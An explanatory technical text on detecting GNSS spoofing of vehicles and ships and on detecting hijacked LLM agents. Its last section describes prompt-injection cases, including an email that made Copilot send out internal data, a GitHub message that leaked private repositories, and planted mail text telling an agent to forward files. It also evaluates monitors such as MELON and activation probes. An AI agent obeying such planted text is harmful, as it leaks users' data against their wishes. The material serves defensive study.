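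Cost used to be the main practical objection to N-version programming, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. But these versions are not necessarily independent, since programs written by the same model may well share its mistakes.

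### How a false signal can take over

Many vehicles combine all their sensors into one estimate, usually with a Kalman filter, instead of having the sensors vote. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues tested whether this protects a self-driving car from GPS spoofing. They studied the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo system, which combines GPS, an inertial unit and a laser scanner that matches the surroundings to a detailed map.

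Combining the sensors usually helped. Even when the researchers worked out the most effective attack possible, the estimated position moved by less than 50 centimetres in 71% of the results, short of the 90 or so needed to drive a car off the road. But in a few it moved by over 2 metres. These attacks began when sensor noise or software errors had made the filter's estimate less certain, so the filter gave the GPS more weight. The false signal then pulled the estimate so far from the truth that the filter's test for bad readings rejected the correct position from the laser scanner.

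Shen and colleagues turned this into an attack called FusionRipper. It looks for a moment when the filter is vulnerable, then increases the false offset exponentially. On six recorded drives, with two minutes for the attack and the best settings for each drive, it pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. Success took less than 35 seconds on average. A real attacker would have to find good settings first. With settings found by a method that takes at most half a day, the success rates fell to 84% and 81%. The researchers did not test the attack on a car on a road, and they assumed that the attacker followed the car closely and could track its position accurately.

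The survey boat should calculate a position from each source separately and compare these positions directly before combining them, so that a false signal can't influence the estimate it is checked against. If a false satellite position is 30 metres from the radar position, the comparison gives a difference of 30 metres, however uncertain the filter's estimate is.

*Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* deals with attacks on several combined sensors at once. The controller adds small movements chosen to make genuine and false readings differ as much as possible. The method worked on a simulated drone given a false satellite position and false laser readings, but it needs some sensors that the designer knows to be secure.

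### Choosing the next source

Sources can share weaknesses that are not obvious from their names. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that use physical signals a sensor was never meant to respond to. For example, a cable can act as an antenna, especially when its length is about a quarter of the radio signal's wavelength. For the marine VHF band, that is roughly half a metre, an ordinary cable length on a small boat. Radio interference can also enter through a power cable. Two sensors that measure different things may therefore fail together if they share a battery or wiring.

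An owner can look for such links in four steps:

1. List every source that could provide the quantity, including instruments already on board for another purpose.
2. For each source, write down its physical principle, power supply, clock, software and supplier.
3. Strike out every item that it shares with a source already in use.
4. Add the source with the fewest items struck out, then repeat the comparison with the enlarged set.

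Suppose the boat already uses a satellite receiver from supplier A, which runs on the main battery and takes its time from the satellites. These are the candidates for a second source of position, with shared items struck out:

| Candidate | Principle | Power | Clock | Software | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another satellite receiver | ~~Satellite signals~~ | ~~Main battery~~ | ~~Satellite time~~ | Its own | B |
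| Radar and charted beacons | Radio echoes | ~~Main battery~~ | ~~Satellite time~~ | Navigation computer | C |
| Echo sounder and depth chart | Sound echoes | Survey battery | Its own | Survey computer | ~~A~~ |

The echo sounder shares the least with the other sensors, and a survey boat already carries one. It also measures the danger directly, because the water gets shallower near the bank. But its depth readings are little help in determining position over a flat seabed, and the chart may be out of date, which is often the reason for the survey.

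The number of items struck out is only a rough guide. Using a different physical principle matters more against a spoofer than using a different supplier, but the supplier may matter more against a tampered update. If two sources have similar counts, the owner should choose the one better suited to the attack named in the requirement.

The radar is the best third source, but it and the echo sounder both depend on the chart. An intruder who shifts the whole chart 50 metres would make them agree on a false position and outvote a correct satellite receiver. Checking the chart's signature reduces this risk. The radar should also use the distances to at least two beacons instead of the distance and direction to one, since the direction depends on the compass. If the radar's software uses the satellite position to identify the beacons' echoes, a false position could make it match an echo to the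 wrong beacon.

Some shared items are cheap to replace with separate ones. Giving the radar its own clock, for example, would prevent false satellite time from corrupting the timestamps on its readings. At 2 metres per second, a five-second error looks like a 10-metre difference in position.

### Is every added sensor another way in?

Some engineers object that more sensors give an attacker more to attack. Zhang and colleagues agree that relying on many kinds of sensor greatly enlarges the attack surface, but they add that a false reading does harm only if it dominates the combined estimate. Whether an extra sensor helps therefore depends on how the boat uses its readings.

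Adding sensors makes a system easier to disrupt if any single sensor can trigger an action. If a boat stops whenever two sources disagree, for example, each added sensor gives an attacker another way to stop it. False alarms also increase, because three sources make three pairs to compare and five make ten. If each pair causes one false alarm a day, the boat with five sources has ten a day, while its contract allows one.

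With majority voting, whether adding a source helps depends on whether it makes the total odd or even. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each source independently. With three sources, the chance that the correct ones no longer form a majority is 2.8%. A fourth source raises it to 5.2%, because two corrupted sources can now tie with two correct ones, and there are more possible pairs to corrupt. A fifth reduces it to 0.9%. An owner who can afford only four sensors might do better to keep the fourth as a spare.

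The objection is strongest for sensors with a network connection. A camera that downloads its own updates, for example, may let an intruder onto the boat's internal network. Pajic and colleagues warn that redundancy can fail once an attacker reaches the network that carries the measurements, because the attacker may then be able to falsify all of them. Voting does not protect against this. A sensor with a network connection should have its own one-way cable to the monitor, and if the owner cannot provide one, the boat is probably safer without the sensor.

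## Detecting false satellite navigation signals

So far, the survey boat has used only the position calculated by its satellite receiver. The receiver also measures each signal's strength and arrival time, and how its own clock is running. False signals can disturb these measurements before the reported position has moved far.

Not every receiver passes the measurements on. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* that each processing stage between the antenna and the position discards some of the evidence of interference. Some older phones gave programs only a position, while Android phones have supplied a few of the raw measurements since 2016. An owner choosing a receiver for a boat should therefore consider which measurements it outputs as well as its accuracy.

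### How a receiver finds its position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a repeating code, together with a message that gives the time and the satellite's orbit. The receiver notes when the code arrives and multiplies its travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, so tiny timing errors matter. The receiver's own clock is always slightly wrong, which makes every distance wrong by the same amount:

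measured distance = true distance + c × b

Here c is the speed of light and b is the clock's error. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it must solve for four unknowns: latitude, longitude, height and b.

A spoofer moves the boat's reported position by changing the signals' arrival times. To shift the position 50 metres west, the spoofer delays the signal from a satellite halfway up the eastern sky by about 0.12 microseconds and advances the signal from one halfway up the western sky by the same amount.

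The code and message format are public. Bhatti and Humphreys add that the messages are highly predictable, so an attacker can prepare convincing ones in advance. The real signals are weaker than the receiver's own electrical noise when they reach the ground, so a small transmitter can overpower them.

*Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals with noise so that the receiver can no longer determine its position, whereas spoofing makes the receiver report a false position.

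Crude spoofing moves the reported position in one jump. Argo and colleagues describe two rounds of tests that one team ran on phones. In the first, the false position was 144 km away, and the three phones often tracked the false signals but left them out of their position calculations. In the second, the team used 18 phones, reduced the distance to 12 km and jammed the real signals first. These phones were much more likely to report the false position. A receiver that has lost the real signals has to search again, and it may find the false ones. After any loss of signal, an autonomous boat should therefore check the first new fix against its compass and speed log before using it.

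A gradual takeover involves neither a jump nor a loss of signal. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, explain how their spoofer does it:

1. It receives the real signals and calculates what the target's antenna should be receiving.
2. It transmits matching signals, aligned to within a few metres, at a power too low to affect the target.
3. It raises the power slightly above that of the real signals, and the receiver starts to track the false ones.
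4. It slowly changes their timing, and the reported position moves away from the true one.

The capture is complete when each false signal is 2 microseconds (600 metres) away from the real one, or ten times as strong.

### Strength and direction

A receiver's amplifier automatically adjusts its gain to keep the incoming signal at a steady level. Because satellite signals are weaker than the background noise, the gain normally depends on the noise alone, and a nearby transmitter makes the gain drop. The drop shows that someone is transmitting, but not whether they are jamming or spoofing. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (Kriezis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by combining received power with the clarity of the satellite signals. Both raise the power, but jamming obscures the satellite signals, while spoofing leaves the ones it imitates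 clear. The method worked on low-cost commercial receivers at Jammertest, a Norwegian event where engineers can test equipment under controlled interference.

This check adds no hardware, but the gain scale differs between devices, so the owner has to record a baseline for each boat. Shepard and colleagues warn that a power meter will not usually detect false signals that are only slightly stronger than the real ones, and this is the attack that matters most for the boat. An attacker who keeps the power low enough to avoid detection cannot drown out the real signals, which remain as a faint distortion in the receiver's measurements. Some detectors look for this distortion, but signals reflected off water or buildings cause a similar one, particularly when the receiver is moving.

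A signal's direction is harder to fake. If a boat has one antenna at the bow and another a metre behind it, a signal from a satellite low over the bow travels almost a metre farther to the rear antenna, while a signal from directly overhead reaches both at the same time. Genuine signals therefore have a different path difference for each satellite, whereas signals sent from a single transmitter on shore all have the same one. The receiver can measure these differences very precisely by comparing the phases of the radio waves at the two antennas, because the waves are only 19 cm long.

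An attacker could defeat the check by placing several transmitters in different directions, but this is much harder to arrange. The check requires a second antenna and a receiver that can compare phases. Bhatti and Humphreys consider two antennas an especially promising defence for ships because the extra size and cost matter less there than on a small drone. With more antennas, a receiver can also weaken signals from the attacker's direction, as in *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025).

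Many vessels have two satellite antennas in a *satellite compass*, which calculates the heading from differences in the signals' path lengths to each antenna. This heading is useless during a spoofing attack, so checking the satellite position against a compass requires a magnetic compass or gyrocompass.

### Clock jumps and satellites that disagree

The receiver recalculates its clock error with every fix. A quartz clock may gain a microsecond every second, but it does so steadily, so the receiver can predict the next error closely. If a spoofer 620 metres away does not allow for the distance, all its signals arrive 2 microseconds late. A delay common to all the signals looks like a clock error, so the calculated position does not change, but the clock appears to jump.

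This check is also free, and a steadier clock makes it more sensitive. It catches careless spoofers. In 2017, somebody at a navigation conference in Portland left a signal simulator running without properly terminating its output, and phones within about ten metres showed the wrong date or time. A careful attacker disturbs the clock much less. Shepard and colleagues' spoofer measures its own internal delay before it attacks, and an alignment error of 3 metres moves the clock by only a hundredth of a microsecond.

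The receiver can also check the satellites against each other. With four satellites, some combination of position and clock error fits all four distances exactly, even if one of them is false. With five, no combination fits all the distances if one is false, but the receiver can't tell which one, because any four of them still fit. With six, it can leave out each signal in turn, and the remaining five agree only when the false one is left out.

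The counting rule for compasses also applies to satellites, but the receiver must solve for four unknowns, so detecting *s* false signals takes 4 + *s* satellites and excluding them takes 4 + 2*s*. Aviation engineers call this check *receiver autonomous integrity monitoring* (RAIM). It needs no extra hardware, only enough satellites spread across the sky.

RAIM was designed to detect failing satellites, which fail one at a time, but a spoofer can fake the signals from all of them at once. Shepard and colleagues' device produced up to 14 GPS signals that all described the same false position. The distances calculated from such signals agree with each other as closely as genuine ones do. RAIM is more useful during what Argo and colleagues call *partial deception*, when the receiver is tracking a mixture of real and false signals. This may happen at the start of an attack and may not last long.

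A receiver can also compare positions calculated separately from GPS and Galileo, the European system, or from two radio frequencies. The team that tested the three phones suspected that real signals on a second GPS frequency had helped the phones resist spoofing. An attacker has to fake or jam the additional signals too, and the receiver can report jamming. This method requires a receiver that supports several systems and frequencies, but no second antenna.

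### Signed messages

Since July 2025, Galileo has offered a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). With each navigation message, the satellite sends a short code calculated from the message and a secret key. It broadcasts the key about 30 seconds later, and the receiver uses it to check the code. By the time a forger learns the key, the satellites have stopped using it. The receiver can also verify that each key belongs to a chain that Galileo has signed.

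The receiver needs the time from another source, accurate to within about half a minute. Otherwise an attacker could set its clock back and forge messages with keys that are already public. OSNMA's delay also makes it unsuitable as the boat's only defence, because a fast drift leaves just 25 seconds for detection.

OSNMA detects forged messages, including those from an ordinary signal simulator. However, it doesn't authenticate the arrival times from which the receiver calculates its position, so an attacker can retransmit a genuine signed message with altered timing. Because the codes are unpredictable, the attacker has to wait for each one, which tends to add a delay that the clock check may detect.

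OSNMA works on compatible receivers without new hardware. Other receivers cannot use it, including the many phones that get satellite orbits through the mobile network instead of decoding them from the signal. Shepard and colleagues preferred a stronger scheme that puts the signature into the ranging code, which also makes the timing harder to fake.

### A drone that climbed on paper

To detect a false signal, software must compare the satellite receiver's readings with those of other sensors. On 19 June 2012, Shepard and colleagues attacked a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long that weighed about 4.5 kg and cost $80,000, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. It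 hovered 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the transmitter.

The false signals captured the receiver immediately and made it report that the drone was rising. The autopilot compensated by making the drone descend, while a safety pilot stood by to take over. Kerns and colleagues published a fuller study of the capture in 2014.

The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored the satellite height. But its software also used its vertical speed from the satellite receiver to predict the next height, which allowed the false signals to force the drone down. The altimeter must have shown a descent while the receiver reported a climb. Comparing the two directly could have raised an alarm using the sensors already on board.

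The test demonstrated only short-term control. Flying a stolen drone to a chosen spot is far harder than crashing it, because the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react.

In December 2011, Iran obtained an American surveillance drone almost intact, and an Iranian engineer claimed to have jammed its radio link and then spoofed it into landing. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts have suggested that Iran jammed these too, and that the drone fell back on civil signals. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* treats the loss as a reason to fear spoofing but not as proof that it happened. Although the suggested method is conjecture, it shows why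 a receiver should alert its operator when it switches from protected to unprotected signals.

### How soon a ship can notice

In their 2013 yacht experiment, published in 2017, Bhatti and Humphreys put their spoofer on board, with its antenna on the upper aft deck pointed at the ship's receivers above the bridge. They pushed the yacht off its route, slowly at first and then faster, until the error reached 700 metres. From then on, the yacht sailed parallel to the route shown on its display. The captain later said that the bridge had been "absolutely unaware of any difference". Help Net Security's *Hijacking ships and planes with cheap GPS spoofers and laptops* reports this remark and adds that no alarm went off and that the spoofer cost $3,000 to build.

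The experiment is good evidence that a competent crew will accept false positions. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could deceive a crew from another vessel, because the researchers knew the yacht's true position from their own antenna. They argue that an attacker could measure that position well enough by radar.

They also calculated how well a ship could detect such an attack from its compass, its speed log and a model of its motion. Currents are the main difficulty. The model allows for wind and currents that typically push the ship sideways at about 0.2 metres per second and change over a few minutes. If the ship checks its position too often, the drift caused by the spoofer has too little time to become distinguishable from the effects of wind and currents. If it checks too rarely, the attack may be over before the next check.

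For a ship that must stay within 3 km of its route, with one false alarm a month and a spoofer who adds 0.1 to 1 metre of position error per second, the best interval between tests was about 100 minutes. Even then, the worst attack had a 67% chance of taking the ship past the limit undetected. An attack at 0.1 metres per second is hard to detect because it adds only 600 metres of error between tests, twice the normal error of about 300 metres that the model implies. At 1 metre per second, the ship passes the 3 km limit in 50 minutes, so half of these attacks finish before any test.

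The chance of missing the worst attack exceeded 90% for limits of 400 metres or less, and fell close to zero only at 7 km. A ship can therefore rely on its own motion to expose a spoofer in mid-ocean, but not when approaching a harbour. The survey boat's cumulative sums did much better in theory, mainly because that calculation assumed the owner had accounted for the current.

Bhatti and Humphreys doubted that any detector using a ship's usual navigation sensors would reliably catch a subtle attack in time. Comparing radar echoes with charted coasts and buoys would help considerably, but the echoes often don't match the charts because of tides, coarse charts and radar errors, so many crews do not trust the comparison. Positions broadcast by nearby ships cannot replace this check, because they also come from satellite receivers and are easy to falsify.

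### Interference at sea and in the air

Interference is now common enough that a ship may encounter it without being targeted. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) cites a count of more than 10,000 ships affected in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first quarter. That count covers all malicious interference, including jamming. Raymaker and colleagues looked specifically for spoofing and found over 17,000 episodes of physically impossible movement between late November 2024 and early February 2025, lasting 31,000 hours in total.

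In January 2026, fourteen coastal states of the Baltic and North Sea blamed Russia for interference in European waters and warned that "all vessels are at risk", as quoted in Maritime Magazine's *Fourteen European nations announce unprecedented new phase in shadow fleet enforcement*.

The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, while a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in a single month. The two figures count different things, so comparing them cannot show a trend.

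Accidents are harder to attribute than interference. On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on its way from Sudan and stayed there for more than five weeks. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global reviewed the ship's data and concluded that fake signals had given the crew wrong positions. Raymaker and colleagues found the same spoofing pattern at the same place in data from January, four months before the grounding.

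This makes spoofing the likely cause. The January data show that somebody was spoofing in the area, but not what the crew saw or which other instruments they checked. None of these accounts is an official accident investigation, and the shipping association BIMCO writes that a ship "allegedly" ran aground there after spoofing. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Asks Nations to Stop Jamming GPS, Citing Risk to Shipping* attributes another grounding, that of the Meghna Princess in the Baltic, to jamming rather than spoofing.

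### What regulators ask of receivers

Official bodies have directed many of their demands at governments and operators. In a 2025 joint statement, IMO, ICAO and the UN's telecommunications agency expressed "grave concern" and urged states to protect the satellite navigation frequencies. RNT Foundation's *Governments Start Asking Shipping The Uncomfortable Questions On GNSS Spoofing* (July 2026) reported that governments had begun to ask shipping companies what they do about interference. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (November 2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration needed to do more to protect aviation from spoofing and jamming.

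Some rules apply to the receiver itself. Certified aircraft receivers must check satellites against each other, which protects against a failed satellite but not against false signals that agree with each other. EU rules for the second version of the smart tachograph, which records lorry drivers' hours, require support for OSNMA. This lets the receiver reject forged messages, but not genuine ones that an attacker has delayed.

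In 2012, Shepard and colleagues proposed requiring navigation systems to pass a laboratory test of four standard attacks. A system would pass if it either detected each attack or was unaffected by it. The requirement would apply to non-recreational drones weighing more than 18 pounds (8 kg) in the national airspace, a limit that would have exempted the Hornet Mini. The proposal does not specify a false alarm rate, so a buyer would have to add one.

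### Choosing two or three checks

The free checks on power, clock and satellite consistency are worth switching on wherever the receiver supports them, and so is OSNMA. Independent evidence adds expense, weight or effort, so the owner has to choose which kinds to use. The choice depends on how much the vehicle can carry, how quickly it gets into danger and what it can observe besides satellites.

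The survey boat is most like the ship in the table below. It has room for a second antenna, and its echo sounder can warn of the bank. For an airliner, the inertial comparison works only if satellite fixes do not continually correct the inertial unit, because a false satellite position would then spread to the inertial unit too.

| Vehicle | Checks to rely on | Why they suit it | What may still get through |
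|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Received power and clock; satellite speed and height against inertial unit and altimeter | They add no weight and can react within seconds | Well-aligned, weak signals that move it slowly sideways |
| Ship | Direction of arrival with two antennas; position against radar and depth | It has space for the antennas, and unknown currents hide a slow drift from compass and log | Several transmitters at once, far from any coast or charted depth |
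| Airliner | Position against an uncorrected inertial unit; distances to ground radio beacons; clock jumps | It already carries the instruments, and its inertial position drifts by only a few kilometres an hour | A drift slower than the inertial unit's own, out of range of beacons |

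## Detecting a hijacked software agent

Suppose the survey company also uses a software agent in its office to read mail, find files and answer routine questions. The agent consists of a large language model, which generates text, and a program that turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a *tool call*, such as a request to open a file or send a message, the program carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. The agent is therefore an autonomous system with text as its sensor input and tools as its actuators.

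*Prompt injection* is text planted in material an agent reads, which the agent mistakes for an instruction. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) lists demonstrated attacks on products in use. In one, a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything. In another, a message on the code-sharing site GitHub led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories.

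### How far the comparison with spoofing holds

An attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it. As with satellite spoofing, this doesn't require breaking into the system. The agent's program, settings and model stay unchanged, so every fingerprint matches.

However, a false position can only misinform the boat's autopilot. It cannot order the boat to lower its sonar, because the software treats the receiver's output as numbers. A language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from data. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) compares this with a computer security rule that a piece of memory may hold data or executable code, but not both. An injected email breaks the equivalent rule by acting as both a false reading and a forged command.

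A detector also cannot predict what the next email should say, whereas the boat can use physics to predict its next position to within metres. The email may even be genuine and its request harmless in itself. It becomes an attack because the user did not ask for the action. The detector therefore has to look at what the agent does after reading the text, or at how the text changes the model's internal state.

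### Running the agent twice

A hijacked agent follows the planted text, so its next action should stay much the same if someone removes the user's request. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turned this idea into a detector:

1. Before each action, MELON collects everything the tools have returned so far.
2. It gives this text to a second run of the agent, with the user's request replaced by a neutral one: summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
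3. It stores every tool call that this masked run produces.
4. It compares the real agent's next calls with all the stored ones, since the masked run may reach the planted task sooner.
5. If two calls are similar enough, it stops the agent before the call takes effect.

MELON compares two runs of the agent that share only the outside text, so matching actions are a warning sign, whereas agreement between redundant compasses is reassuring. It compares emails by recipient only, so differently worded messages to the same address still match.

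Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, office, Slack and travel agents with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o, the average success rate of four kinds of attack fell from 16.06% to 0.24%. For the most effective kind, it fell from 51% to 1%. But when there were no attacks, the share of user tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 80% to 68%. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, although its two runs can happen in parallel.

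It raised false alarms on nine of the 97 tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider these real security risks rather than errors. Such requests are risky, but an office that works from shared to-do lists would get the same alarm every day.

Of 66 attacks that evaded MELON across three models, 48 succeeded through the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. These 48 involved no harmful tool call for MELON to compare.

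Zhu and colleagues also propose averaging the results of *n* masked runs, each with a different neutral request. They give this upper limit on the false alarm rate:

error ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

Here θ is the alarm threshold and μ is the average similarity score in normal operation. With 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an average score of 0.3, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. The formula assumes that the runs make independent errors. But they all use the same model and read the same text, so they may fail together far more often than independent runs would, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. The agent would also need 100 extra model runs per step.

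AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses the user's request, which MELON hides. It gives a separate language model the request and the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. The model does not see the text that the tools returned, including the planted email.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested this monitor on recorded AgentDojo runs. It flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of normal ones with an open Llama model, and 88% and 4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But on *AgentDrift* (2026), a set of 12,536 synthetic agent records, the Sonnet version flagged 31% of runs without an attack. Over a quarter of those runs were deliberately difficult.

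### Profiles of normal tool calls

A baseline records which tools an agent normally calls, in what order and under what conditions. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the log of a gateway between the agent and its tools, so it needs no access to the model.

One example in TraceAegis is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. The agent looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then contacts one or more departments. TraceAegis sorts the agent's tools into levels according to which calls lead to which. Departments that the agent contacts in varying order go on the same level, so contacting orthopaedics and then psychiatry counts as the same behaviour as the reverse. TraceAegis then splits each run into short sequences, and a language model summarises the conditions for each, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

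A new run fails if it contains an unknown sequence, such as contacting a department before looking up the symptoms. It also fails if a familiar sequence occurs under the wrong conditions, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for this agent, and the same numbers for a purchasing agent. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal hospital runs. Judging by the published scores, it also raised about 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs, compared with about 108 when it used the smaller Gemma-3-27B. In a trial at a technology company, testers disturbed the workflow of an agent that looks for software flaws, and TraceAegis found 132 of the 140 anomalies.

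These agents follow fixed procedures, but an office assistant gets many kinds of requests. Its profile would have to be looser or would cause more false alarms, like the one set off when the underwater glider dived at an unfamiliar angle.

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, examined which parts of the record reveal an attack. The detectors in this study, unlike TraceAegis, learned from labelled attacks as well as normal runs. Zavrak scored them by AUROC, the measure Bezemskij and colleagues used for their robot, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tool names, response lengths and a short code for each call's settings gave only 0.64. With the content of the calls and responses added, the best detector reached 0.975. It found 93% of attacks and flagged 7% of normal runs.

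On a more varied set with 2,084 tools, the best AUROC was 0.784. That detector found 61% of attacks and flagged 21% of normal runs. Attacks that changed only what the agent sent to a tool were especially hard to find, and one of Zavrak's detectors caught just 37% of them. This matters for the mail agent because an attack on it may change only one recipient. Zavrak's detectors also work only after the session ends, so they can help an investigator but can't stop the agent from sending a file out.

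New tools can make an agent's profile unreliable. Abbasi and colleagues trained a small neural network on sequences of tool calls, then hid the tool names during testing to imitate unfamiliar tools. With every name hidden, the network's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false alarm rate on unattacked runs rose from 4.5% to 74%. Randomly hiding some names during training kept the false alarm rate between 5% and 7%. An owner who gives an agent new tools should record a new baseline, as after a software update.

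### Reading the model's activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is too high.

Abdelnabi and colleagues compare the activations before and after the model reads outside text:

score = w · (a₂ − a₁) + b

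The model's activations are a₁ after it reads the user's request alone and a₂ after it reads the request and the outside text together. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. On six models, the best probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, even on kinds of attack that were not in the training data. On a harder private set of about 13,000 examples, one probe scored 0.934, and 0.989 after retraining. The method requires two passes through the model but no text generation, which takes more computation.

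That work dealt mainly with a single request and a block of text. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents that make a series of tool calls. Across eight open models, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979 when the tasks, attacks and agent instructions were all new.

Some of this success may have little to do with detecting injection. Kale and Vishwanath scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test using only seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the text. AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, so a detector can do well without examining the model.

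Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run without the injection. In applications seen in training, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of harmless notices formatted like attacks. These figures fell to 17% and 11% when they added such cases to the training data and used a slightly different classifier. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in training, the new probes caught 95% of successful attacks in familiar applications and 82% in new ones.

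A probe takes little extra computation because it reuses calculations that the model makes anyway. It can screen every text and send suspicious ones to a slower check by another language model. At the default threshold, the standard probes triggered 315,000 second checks per million tool outputs, and the new ones triggered 74,000. At one second per check, these would take 88 hours and 21 hours respectively. Probes need the model's activations, which most commercial services do not give customers, so the owner must run the model or rely on its provider. Anthropic uses injection probes across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath.

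Filters that read only the text avoid this problem, but some raise too many false alarms to be usable on agents. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found false alarm rates from 0% to over 90% on harmless tool outputs. One filter flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of AgentDojo's outputs, so an owner should test a filter on the kind of text the agent will read.

### A summary that forwards a file

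A manager asks the survey company's agent to summarise the morning's mail. One message contains planted text telling the agent to forward the price list to an outside address, and the agent prepares to do so. On another day, the manager tells the agent to do whatever the harbour master's email asks. That email asks for the survey plan, and the agent forwards it. The detectors would probably react like this:

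| Detector | Planted instruction | Harbour master's request |
|---|---|---|
| MELON | The masked run forwards a file to the same address: alarm | The masked run also obeys the email: false alarm |
| AlignmentCheck | The manager asked for a summary, not a forward: alarm | The manager asked for this action: no alarm |
| Tool-call profile | No recorded summary ends with a forwarded file: alarm | No alarm if the agent has handled similar requests before |
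| Activation probe | The score rises when the agent reads the message: alarm | The score may also rise, because this email contains an instruction too |

The probe can raise an alarm earlier than MELON, before the agent has chosen an action. It would also raise one if the agent read the planted text and ignored it, whereas MELON would not, because the real run would contain no matching call. An alarm about a failed attack interrupts work, but the company learns from it that someone is targeting it.

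If the company is mainly worried about files leaving the office, a written rule may work better than any of these detectors. The mail program could hold every file addressed to a new outside recipient until the manager confirms it through a channel the agent cannot use. The rule would not protect against a misleading summary.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. An office agent will probably meet far fewer. The table applies published rates to 1,000 runs, of which 20 are hijacked:

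| Detector and test | Real alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o on AgentDojo | about 20 | 91 |
| TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 on hospital runs | 19 | 33 |
| Zavrak's best detector on its main test set | 19 | 70 |
| AlignmentCheck, Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDojo | 18 | 37 |
| AlignmentCheck, Sonnet 5.5 on AgentDrift | 17 | 307 |

The figure for MELON's real alarms is an estimate based on how much successful attacks fell. The tests differ too much to rank the detectors, but false alarms outnumber real ones in every row. At this attack rate, a detector that reached an AUROC of 0.879 in Abbasi and colleagues' tests would raise about 12 false alarms for each real one.

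Test results may also not hold for the owner's agent. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, although the same designs scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. Some of the detectors relied on features of the record that an attacker can influence. More generally, attackers who adapt to a known detector succeed much more often than results on fixed test sets suggest.

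### Asking the agent whether it is compromised

Asking an agent whether it has been hijacked is unreliable because the answer comes from the same model, with the same planted text in its input. An attack that changes the agent's actions may also change its answer. Like the boat's monitor, a detector for a software agent therefore needs to run where the agent's tools cannot reach it.

An agent may also give a wrong answer without trying to deceive. When Abdelnabi and colleagues asked models which tasks they had received, the models often gave generic answers and sometimes invented instructions. Dong and colleagues found that a model's activations can clearly indicate an injection even when the model carries it out. The activations may therefore show an injection even if the agent's answer contains no warning.

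An agent's admission that it has been hijacked is more useful than its denial. In two of Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests, where the planted text was written to disguise its purpose, all the open models named the injected task when asked. Suppose 2% of runs are hijacked, and that 10% of hijacked agents and 1% of the others report a problem. A report then raises the probability of hijacking from 2% to about 17%, while a denial lowers it only to 1.8%. The operator should investigate a report, but should not dismiss another detector's alarm because of a denial.

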